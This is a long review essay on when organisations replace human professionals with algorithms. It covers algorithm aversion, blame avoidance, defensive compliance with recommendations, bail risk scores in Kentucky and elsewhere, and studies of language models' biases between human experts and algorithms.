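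Later work suggests that people prefer humans in some cases and algorithms in others. Pethig and Kroenung reviewed 17 studies and found that people regularly preferred humans. The preference was stronger after people had seen an algorithm fail, when the task was subjective or moral, and among experts. The two exceptions involved numerical or financial advice.

The type of task may also explain why the algorithm did best in the first of Pethig and Kroenung's experiments. That experiment asked for a forecast of someone's chances of finding work, while the second asked who should decide on a job application. But the type of task doesn't always matter. Demirdag expected people to object more to an algorithm that set bonuses than to one that decided loans, since they saw bonuses as more subjective, and found no such difference.

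People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whether they are using it or are subject to it. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even by only 2%. Newman and colleagues point out that an employee up for promotion has no such control.

People seem to start out preferring that a human, rather than an algorithm, make most decisions about them. Suspecting that the particular human will be prejudiced against them weakens this preference and can sometimes reverse it. A general belief that humans are biased appears to have less effect.

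Many people who worry about human weaknesses would rather have AI help than take over. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study of patients, several participants thought that AI could make up for doctors' stress and fatigue. One imagined how a cardiologist might feel by the 39th patient of the day. They still agreed unanimously that the cardiologist and patient should make the final decision together.

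Their reluctance may be a mistake. Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, argues that people worry a lot about machines' bias against humans but hardly at all about humans' bias against machines, which can also hurt people if it leads them to reject a better decision-maker. Pethig and Kroenung doubt that many companies will let applicants choose between a human and an algorithm, or even tell them which one assessed them.

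### Do the people who buy these systems think they remove bias?

Managers, unlike applicants, choose between staff and software. They may hold the mistaken belief that using technology removes bias, which *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) calls "technological protection". A manager who believed this would need only evidence that the staff were biased to buy the software, and might not ask for any evidence about the software itself.

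Pearson and colleagues took the idea from earlier research and did not measure how many people hold it. Their experiment tested whether people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from AI. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half computer-generated, with advice on which was which. The advice was right half the time. Participants followed it on 48.4 faces when they thought it came from AI and on 46.9 when they thought it came from humans, but the difference was not significant.

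Among people who thought they were getting AI advice, those with fewer negative views of AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Views of AI made no significant difference among people who thought the advice was human. Enthusiasts may therefore be easier to mislead with a faulty system. This would be a concern for procurement, since the person who proposes buying a system is quite likely to be an enthusiast. But the finding may not apply to decisions about replacing a department, which are quite different from judging faces one at a time.

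There is little direct evidence on executives and purchasers, and none of the experiments above were designed to study them. The executives who underestimated noise in the survey described earlier may even have been overrating their staff, which is slight evidence against distrust as a motive.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether distrust of staff makes managers prefer a machine. Researchers could show purchasing managers that the staff and the machine have the same error rates, both overall and for each group of customers, and tell half the managers about a discrimination complaint against the staff. Since the managers would already know the error rates, the complaint should make little difference. If those who heard about it were much more likely to buy the machine, distrust of the staff would be part of the reason.

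People within an organisation can disagree about replacing human judgment. Newman and colleagues describe how Google's personnel analysts proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion decisions. Management could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate, but the company's engineers rejected them.

### Language models that choose between humans and algorithms

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models repeatedly put AI first when asked to recommend options in several fields. A manager who asks one how to improve a department may therefore get an answer that favours automation before anyone has compared the staff with the software.

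Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested how language models choose between a human and an algorithm for a task. In mid-2024, they first asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. All eight models rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

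The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that judged only by the record would have bet on humans and algorithms equally often. The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. For heart disease, the split was closer. They chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and made no choice in the remaining cases. When both predictors were called algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, which suggests that the preference came from describing one predictor as a human expert.

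The models stated more trust in humans but bet on algorithms. Economists similarly distinguish people's stated preferences from those their choices reveal, though Bo and colleagues caution that a model's output doesn't mean it has preferences of its own.

In January 2026 they repeated the tests with six newer models and got considerably different results. The newer models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and their remaining lean towards algorithms was only borderline significant (p = 0.06). Their stated trust, however, had shifted towards algorithms. Average ratings for humans and algorithms were now nearly equal, but the models rated the algorithm higher more often than not. The models therefore favoured algorithms more in their stated trust than in their bets, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Results like these may not hold for the next generation of models.

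Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, studied a subtler kind of delegation, in which a model combines two predictions into one. They gave GPT-4 a prediction from each of two sources, along with each source's performance in the previous round, and calculated how much weight it gave to each. If *h* is the human's prediction, *a* the algorithm's and *f* the model's final answer, the weight on the human is

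|*a* − *f*| / (|*h* − *f*| + |*a* − *f*|).

If the human predicts 40, the algorithm predicts 60 and the model answers 52, the human prediction has a weight of 8/20, or 40%. When the two sources had similarly high error rates, GPT-4 gave human predictions about 1.5 percentage points less weight than predictions from an unidentified source. Calling the source an algorithm made no significant difference. GPT-4's stated trust in the sources did not differ significantly either, so asking the model which source it trusted would not have exposed the bias.

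A difference of 1.5 points is small. According to the paper's abstract, the model also penalised human errors more severely than algorithmic ones, but the regression results don't really support this. The weight fell at least as fast after an algorithm's errors as after a human's, and just started slightly higher for the algorithm.

Even a small bias could matter if a company used a model to divide thousands of cases between its staff and its software. Work would gradually move from the staff to the software, even though no manager had decided to distrust the staff.

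### The dispute over AI judges

Zoe McCallum's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Inforrm, November 2026) makes a half-joking case for AI judges. An AI judge has read everything and doesn't get hungry, whereas a well-known study found that parole boards were far more lenient just after lunch (other researchers have disputed its explanation). McCallum answers the objection that AI is biased with figures on human judges. The share who are black has risen from 1.4% to only 1.6% in ten years, women make up 30% of the senior courts, and 70% of judges used to be barristers. Developers, by contrast, can choose what to train an AI on.

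A consistent machine would remove any noise that hunger adds to judges' decisions. The diversity figures are weaker evidence because they show who the judges are, not whether they treat anyone unfairly. Developers could train a fairer AI judge, but that doesn't mean they have done so.

Downes (2026) responded to McCallum's article the next day in a commentary, *I would rather be judged by a robot*, saying that the article misses why being judged by a machine doesn't feel right. Downes argues that humans can sense countless variations between people's situations, even if they can't name them or give them as reasons. Downes points to the brain's 86 billion neurons and calls AIs "toys in comparison".

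This resembles the Victorian actuaries' defence of their discretion, and outsiders again have no way to tell insight from prejudice. The number of neurons doesn't help them do so or show that human judges decide better. Downes may still be right about how people feel, since Newman and colleagues found much the same worry about what an algorithm leaves out.

Some judges object to replacing human judges with AI for reasons that greater accuracy would not address. *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports that the Australian chief justice Peter Quinlan thinks a machine's lack of conscious experience could make the law "inhuman". Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, made a related argument in June. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he accepts that AI can help judges manage large amounts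 of material, but says that judging also requires empathy and a "moral and emotional response".

Sumption adds that people will not accept an adverse decision from a machine as readily as one from a human. Researchers can test this claim, unlike the point about empathy. Newman and colleagues' first experiment partly supports him, because people found layoffs less fair when an algorithm chose who would lose their job. But they objected about as much when an algorithm decided promotions, so their objection was not specific to bad news. Nobody in these experiments was on trial, and a defendant who expected the judge to be prejudiced might well prefer the machine.

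## Does handing a decision to an algorithm protect managers and officials from blame?

Blame avoidance means arranging a decision so that, if it goes badly, people blame someone or something else. It is easy to mistake for distrust of staff. Suppose the director of a council's care services has to cut the hours of help that disabled people get at home. The director replaces the social workers' assessments with a scoring system and explains that the social workers were inconsistent. That may well be true, but the director would also rather tell an angry family that the system set their hours than admit to having cut them, even if the social workers had been consistent.

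Blame adds a term to the sum that decides whether a manager replaces a person. If *b* is the value to the manager of the blame they expect to escape, in the same units as accuracy and savings, the manager will switch when

*m′* − *p′* + *s* + *b* > 0.

Even if switching saves nothing, a manager who believes that the machine gets 80% of cases right and the staff 84% will replace the staff if escaping blame (*b*) is worth more to the manager than four percentage points of accuracy. The manager may also be wrong about *b*, since it depends on how other people react when something goes wrong.

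### Hiding behind a machine in the laboratory

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested those reactions with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. The agent was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, and everyone saw a chart of how well the possible agents had done. The computer then picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third participant received extra money only if it was right.

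In the punishment stage, the third participant could add up to €4 to the pay of the person who had made the choice, or take up to €4 away. They set an amount for each of four possible cases before learning which one applied.

| Average change in pay | When the agent was a person | When the agent was an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer, wrong | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
| Agent's answer, wrong | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |
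| Own answer, right | +€2.03 | +€2.38 |
| Agent's answer, right | +€2.09 | +€2.70 |

On average, even people who failed received a reward, so punishment here mostly means a smaller reward. People whose algorithm failed got 44 cents more than people who failed by themselves (p = 0.041), while people whose human agent failed got 10 cents more, which was not significant.

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to a person. But they compared each kind of delegation only with doing the work oneself, not with the other kind. The published averages and spreads imply that the direct comparison, €1.30 against €0.83, would not be significant (p of about 0.2). An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found a difference in the opposite direction, with people rewarding delegation to a machine less than delegation to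 a person.

The participants did not seem to be looking for a scapegoat either. 
When the agent was an algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, a difference that was not significant. Those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which is what someone trying to help the third participant would do.

### Avoiding one's own blame

People may also want to avoid blaming themselves. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied this in two experiments with 5,639 participants, none of whom faced any punishment. Participants chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A for seven children. They could also pass the choice on, and would then never learn the result. In the first experiment, 17% of those who could pass it to an AI did so, compared with 7% of those who could pass it to another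 participant. In the second, with broader samples of Germans and Americans, the figures were 28% and 18%.

These participants were deciding for children who had no say, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that people mostly want humans to make decisions about them.

The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical. With real money, delegation to the AI rose from 26% to 30%, while delegation to a person fell from 21% to 16%. Hüholt and Szech's explanation is that a real choice is a heavier burden, and that people are more comfortable passing it to an AI. Someone who hands a moral choice to a stranger has little excuse, since the stranger is no better qualified, but someone who hands it to an AI can tell themselves that the AI is better qualified.

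Participants' ratings of AI fit this explanation, since the people with the most use for a capable AI rated it highest. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such choices at 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a person rated it at 2.47 in both cases.

The participants' written reasons in the first experiment show a similar pattern. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 30 wrote that it would make a better decision, and 13 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, one expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. Nobody had told the participants anything about the AI's quality. The AI was a neural network trained to imitate the participants who had decided for themselves.

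The shift in ratings is small and could have a cause other than self-deception. Participants might reasonably infer that an AI was fairly good at allocating real money if researchers let it do so. But if Hüholt and Szech are right, blame and overrating are not separate motives, because a manager who wants to escape blame (*b*) may come to believe that the machine is more accurate (*m′*) and would then sincerely give accuracy as the reason for using it.

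### When people don't take the cover

*Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022), a German experiment with 288 graduate students and young professionals, suggests a different answer. Participants imagined being an executive who had to predict how well ten software engineers would perform. Some were told that the company would promote the engineers with the highest scores, and others that it would dismiss those with the lowest. All could delegate the predictions to an algorithm. If people use algorithms to avoid blame, they should delegate more often when the engineers could be dismissed.

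Only 23% of participants delegated the decision to the algorithm. The rate was 25% in the dismissal group and 21% in the promotion group, a difference well within chance. Seeing the algorithm at work had a larger effect. Among participants who first watched it make ten predictions, some of them wrong, 15% delegated, compared with 30% of those who had not, even though the algorithm was about as accurate as the participants. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to algorithms outweighed the desire to avoid blame.

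The experiment was a fairly weak test of blame avoidance because participants had little blame to avoid. The engineers were imaginary, and nobody would ask the participants for an explanation.

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, asked 143 managers to forecast sales of walking frames, starting from a recommendation by either a marketing expert or an AI. In both cases the recommendation was poor because it came from a formula unsuited to rising sales. Managers whose final forecast was off by more than 10% had to write a justification to the board, which would question whether they were fit for their job. Some managers were exempt from this requirement if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

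| | Average change to the forecast, with no way out | Average change, with a way out | Average final error, with no way out | Average final error, with a way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 5.05% | 2.76% | 16.98% | 18.40% |
| AI adviser | 5.18% | 5.99% | 16.96% | 16.97% |

When a human adviser could take the blame, managers corrected the bad forecast about half as much and ended up slightly less accurate. When an AI could take the blame, they corrected it no less than usual. The rule was the same for both advisers, so managers were turning down protection from an AI that they accepted from a human. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubted that their superiors would accept an AI as the culprit. Managers were more willing to shift blame to an AI if they felt comfortable interacting with one, which the researchers treat as a sign that they found it socially competent.

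The difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and only 23 managers had a human adviser they could blame. Still, this experiment resembles office work more closely than the others do, and it suggests that a manager who wants to avoid blame might prefer a consultant to an algorithm.

### Where the blame goes

Whatever managers expect, using an algorithm protects them from blame only if other people judge them more leniently for it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 633 Americans judged people who had kept money that could have gone to a charity. They could spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishment. On average they spent 5.4 points on someone who had acted without advice, 4.3 (about a fifth less) on someone who had followed advice to be selfish,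 and 6.1 on someone who had ignored advice to be generous. It made no difference to the punishment whether the advice came from GPT-4 or a person, although the evaluators held people who followed the AI more responsible.

Public officials may not get even this reduction in blame. In survey experiments from 2021 and 2022, 4,188 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In the first two samples, people blamed a judge who had followed an algorithm's advice slightly more than one who had decided alone (by 9% of the scale). Legal scholars had feared the opposite, that a judge who followed an algorithm could pass the blame to it. People in these samples also put slightly more blame on a judge who had rejected an algorithm's advice to imprison the driver than on one who had decided alone (6%). In a third sample, neither difference was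 significant.

People also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. Those who placed more blame on a judge who followed the advice tended to think that the judge should have relied on their own judgment, and one respondent remarked that judges "hold the office". Advice from a probation officer protected judges from blame no more than advice from an algorithm did.

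These results may differ from Leib and colleagues' partly because the evaluators in that study judged ten combinations of advice and behaviour in a row, which made the advice hard to overlook. Voters usually hear about one case. They also expect a judge to use judgment, and may expect less of someone in an online money game. The survey evidence is more relevant to politicians, and it suggests that an algorithm does little to protect an official from blame when they are publicly responsible for the decision. In England, ministers had to abandon the algorithm's 2020 exam grades within four days.

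A manager may be better protected by pairing an employee with an AI, because the employee can end up with the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a bank where a team of two had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, people gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being that human themselves. They appeared to see the AI as having little freedom to act otherwise, and so saw the human as the one who could have stopped the mistake.

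M. C. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The studies did not measure how much people blamed the manager who set up the team, so they cannot show that the manager escapes blame. But they do suggest that keeping an employee beside a machine could be useful to a manager because the employee can take the blame, whatever the employee's skill.

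The law does not let a company pass its liability to software, since an AI system cannot be a defendant. Jurors may shift the blame anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 mock jurors accounts of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. At first, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Jurors often moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user, which suggests that they did not see the AI as solely the company's responsibility. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

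### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Blame also matters when a professional still makes the decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges decide within minutes, over the phone, whether an arrested person must put up money to leave jail. A checklist, based mostly on criminal history, gave each defendant up to 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. Court staff could tell the judge whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The scoring stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk".

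This makes Kentucky a useful natural experiment. A judge who already knows that a defendant is a moderate risk learns nothing about the defendant from a recommendation to be lenient. If algorithms affected judges only by informing them, the recommendation should have changed nothing. If the recommendation reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, lenient decisions should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

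Albright compared how decisions changed for the two groups, then looked more closely at defendants just below and just above the 14 points that counted as high risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to what would otherwise have happened. Part of this increase came about because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases and that, after accounting for the rest, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

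A second check used people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a checklist that these people were low risk, yet the share of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that liability gives judges a reason to be harsh. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A recommendation to be lenient weakens that reason by letting judges blame the legislature. Judges in New York have done this in court, saying they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

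The data record judges' decisions but not their motives, so liability as the explanation remains an inference. Judges may instead have seen the recommendation as an instruction from elected lawmakers that they had a duty to respect, or agreed with it because that was easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. The survey experiments also suggest that the public would not have excused them. But judges act on the blame they expect, which may come from newspapers or an election opponent, and their expectations can be wrong.

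In Kentucky, judges were more willing to be lenient when an algorithm's recommendation gave them protection from blame. A recommendation to be harsh would presumably make them less willing. Albright quotes a school therapist on the prospect of overruling a high-risk warning about a pupil: "you're just going to let them go?"

### Following advice that one thinks is wrong

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the therapist's problem mathematically. It treats a recommendation as a default. A professional who departs from the default incurs a personal penalty, on top of the harm done, only if the departure turns out to be wrong.

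Suppose jailing a harmless defendant does 1 unit of harm and releasing someone who reoffends does 3. The algorithm recommends jail. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and the defendant reoffends, the judge suffers a further 5 units in bad press and complaints. The judge considers both the algorithm's advice and something the defendant said in court, and puts the chance of reoffending at 15%.

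| | Loss if the defendant would reoffend | Loss if the defendant would not | Expected loss at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Release, counting only the harm | 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Release, counting the harm and the penalty | 8 | 0 | 1.20 |

The judge knows that release is the better decision but still jails the defendant. The judge's personal loss is smaller from jailing the defendant (0.85) than from releasing them (1.20).

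More generally, let *j* be the harm of jailing a harmless person, *r* the harm of releasing someone who reoffends, and *d* the penalty for having defied the advice. A judge who cared only about harm would release anyone whose risk was at most *j*/(*j* + *r*), which is 25% here. When the algorithm recommends jail, the self-protecting judge releases only those whose risk is at most *j*/(*j* + *r* + *d*), or about 11%. This judge therefore follows advice to jail defendants with risks between 11% and 25%, despite believing that advice is wrong.

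This defensive compliance can look the same as automation bias, since both produce errors of commission. But a judge with automation bias would think that jail was right, either because they hadn't listened to the defendant or because they had let the algorithm's advice outweigh what they heard. The defensive judge in the table has already checked the advice and reached a different conclusion, so training people to check it might help with automation bias but wouldn't change this judge's decision.

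One way to test whether people follow advice to avoid blame is to change the penalty and keep the advice the same. Aschauer and colleagues did roughly this by showing all their managers the same poor forecast but letting only some escape blame by accepting it. When the adviser was human, managers who could escape blame corrected the forecast less, so at least part of their compliance was defensive. The study found no such reduction when the adviser was an AI. It therefore remains uncertain how common defensive compliance with machines is among professionals. McLaughlin and Spiess's model cannot settle the question because it assumes the penalty rather than measuring it.

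In the model, the larger the penalty for departing from the algorithm's recommendation, the less often a professional's private information affects the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that losing this information can outweigh everything the algorithm contributes, so in some settings people would decide better without a recommendation.

They suggest having the algorithm less often give the recommendation that people are afraid to defy, and give none when it is unsure, so that there is no default to depart from. An employer could also try to remove the penalty by treating a mistake the same whether or not the person followed the algorithm. That is easier for a firm reviewing sales forecasts than for a court system, which does not control what newspapers print about a judge who overruled a warning.

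## Are algorithms more accurate and fairer than the professionals they would replace?

In most prediction tasks that researchers have studied, a simple formula does at least as well as a trained professional. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly less accurate in 6% to 16%. In around half, the two were about equally accurate, and in such cases an organisation might reasonably choose whichever is cheaper.

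Meehl also gave the classic reason for letting a person overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, because it doesn't take the injury into account. No formula can allow for every fact of that kind. But professionals may think they have found such an exception when they haven't.

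Hiring managers seem to make this mistake. In 2018 Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could still choose low-scoring applicants over high-scoring ones. The managers who most often overruled the test ended up with worse staff. They should have ended up with better staff if they were acting on something they had noticed at interview.

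Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known modern case for algorithms in 2018, with a machine-learning model trained on bail decisions in New York City. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, summarises the results. In simulations, the model could cut misconduct (mostly failing to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. Judges struggled most with the riskiest defendants, releasing those with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk defendants charged with minor offences. Even a model that only imitated the judges did better than they did, presumably because it left out the random inconsistency in their decisions.

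Laboratory comparisons are less one-sided. In some, volunteers with no legal training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. But in the best-known of these studies, the experimenters told volunteers after every prediction whether they were right. Judges don't get this feedback, and volunteers did considerably worse without it.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Most courts that use an algorithm let the judge override it, so they also need to know whether the overrides help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city on the American east coast between October 2016 and March 2020.

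The algorithm there is a scorecard that gives points for things like age, earlier arrests and pending charges. The judge sees a risk score from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, and a report with facts the scorecard leaves out, such as whether the defendant is homeless. Judges generally decide from this report, before a video hearing that lasts under five minutes. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

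A judge's misconduct rate (the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again) is a poor measure of skill on its own, because strict judges release only the people who look safest. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 15 of those released commit misconduct (16.7%), while another releases 70 of 100 and 9 commit misconduct (12.9%). The second judge may predict misconduct better or may just be stricter.

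Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For the lenient judge, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 90 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 13 of those would have committed misconduct (14.4%), the judge's choices added 2.2 percentage points. In general, the effect of a judge's discretion is

Δ = *M* − *A*(*R*),

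where *R* is the share of defendants the judge releases, *M* is the misconduct rate among them, and *A*(*R*) is the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share. If Δ is above zero, discretion made the decisions less accurate.

Court records show *M* but not *A*(*R*), because the judge jailed some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. Someone in jail cannot miss a court date or rob a shop, so nobody knows what these people would have done if released. Researchers could assume that they would have behaved like released people with the same score, but the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the score does not reflect.

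Random assignment fills this gap. The judges work rotating shifts and defendants get whoever is on duty, so among people arrested at the same time and place, each judge's defendants are about equally risky on average. If a judge released every defendant with a score at or below some cut-off, researchers could observe the misconduct rate of that whole group, including people whom stricter colleagues would have jailed.

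Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers estimated the misconduct rate if a judge had released everyone in the group. They plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share of the group that the judge released, drew a line through the points, and read off its value at 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this with other cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

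Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

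The "nearly 70%" has a standard error of 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost all the judges. The 90% is more certain, because at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers relied less on the line and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges.

Of the defendants judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. This suggests that the people in jail were no riskier, on average, than the people the judges had let go. By this estimate, releasing everybody would still have increased total misconduct, because judges released only 83% of defendants. About 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with nearly 15 if all of them had gone free.

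### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was among the better ones. A past career in law enforcement was the only characteristic that did, and it made a judge less likely to be among them.

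Angelova and colleagues think the difference lies in how judges use information the algorithm lacks. For each group of judges, they built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from only the facts available to the algorithm, then compared the judges' performance with the model's. The better judges outperformed their model, so the other information they considered seems to have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, apparently because the extra information distracted them.

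The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct very well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict it. After another defendant out on bail was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges hardly reacted. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones put more weight on race, and the better ones put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

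When releasing defendants, the better judges also set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with a victim. If those conditions reduce misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage comes from changing defendants' behavior rather than predicting it. An algorithm that only decides whom to release and whom to detain would lose that part of the advantage, however accurate its predictions.

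A court might want to let only its good judges override the algorithm, but they are hard to identify. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so skill is real, but the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to act on. If the court has to treat all its judges alike, this study's results favour the algorithm.

A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to have made better decisions than an algorithm would have. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2024) reports a trial in which the judge saw the recommendations of a widely used risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random half of 1,891 cases. Seeing them did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Following them automatically would have led to more mistakes than the judge made, especially by demanding cash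 bail from people who would have behaved without it. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge, though the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

The two studies treat the score's cut-off differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Dane County score with its existing cut-off, which led it to recommend cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, without seeing the score, imposed it in 25%. Angelova and colleagues would have moved the cut-off until the score and the judge were equally lenient. The Dane County score may therefore rank defendants well and perform worse than the judge only because officials set the cut-off too low, which they could change without returning the decision to the judge. The trial also tested just one judge, who may have been unusually good.

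### How good is a risk score?

An algorithm can beat most professionals and still often be wrong. Simple accuracy is a poor measure of how well it predicts. If only 5% of people reoffend, a formula that predicts nobody will reoffend is right 95% of the time. Researchers usually report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

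One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools used in bail decisions. If one person has the outcome a tool predicts, such as rearrest, and another does not, a tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks the two in the wrong order three times in ten. The larger studies found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 for tools used in sentencing.

Most of these tools are scorecards or simple statistical formulas, not modern AI. More advanced methods may not help much, because the tools use only a few facts, such as age and criminal record. When Angelova and colleagues tried a machine-learning model on the same facts as the scorecard, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 percentage points. A tool's moderate AUC is a reason to keep judges only if they predict better than the tool, and most of those 62 judges did not.

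An applicant's score from an algorithm can depend partly on luck. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to score applicants to a selective American university, using the same method but slightly different past data. The two were about equally accurate overall, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. A university that let one of them decide would treat every applicant consistently, but many applicants' results would depend on which model it happened to choose.

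### Wrong targets and biased records

An algorithm may also accurately predict the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they have worse access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this problem. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that fixing it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

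Bail tools have a similar weakness, because courts want to prevent crime but the records show arrests. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a model trained on those arrests will score them as riskier. Testing the model on later arrests won't expose the error, since those records have the same bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust results about missed court dates more, because those depend less on where police patrol.

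Leaving race out of the formula doesn't fully solve this, because other inputs can be correlated with race. Age is one example in American criminal data, where Black defendants tend to be younger. Leaving out a characteristic can even do harm. A tool that ignores sex can overestimate women's risk, because it treats them like men with the same record.

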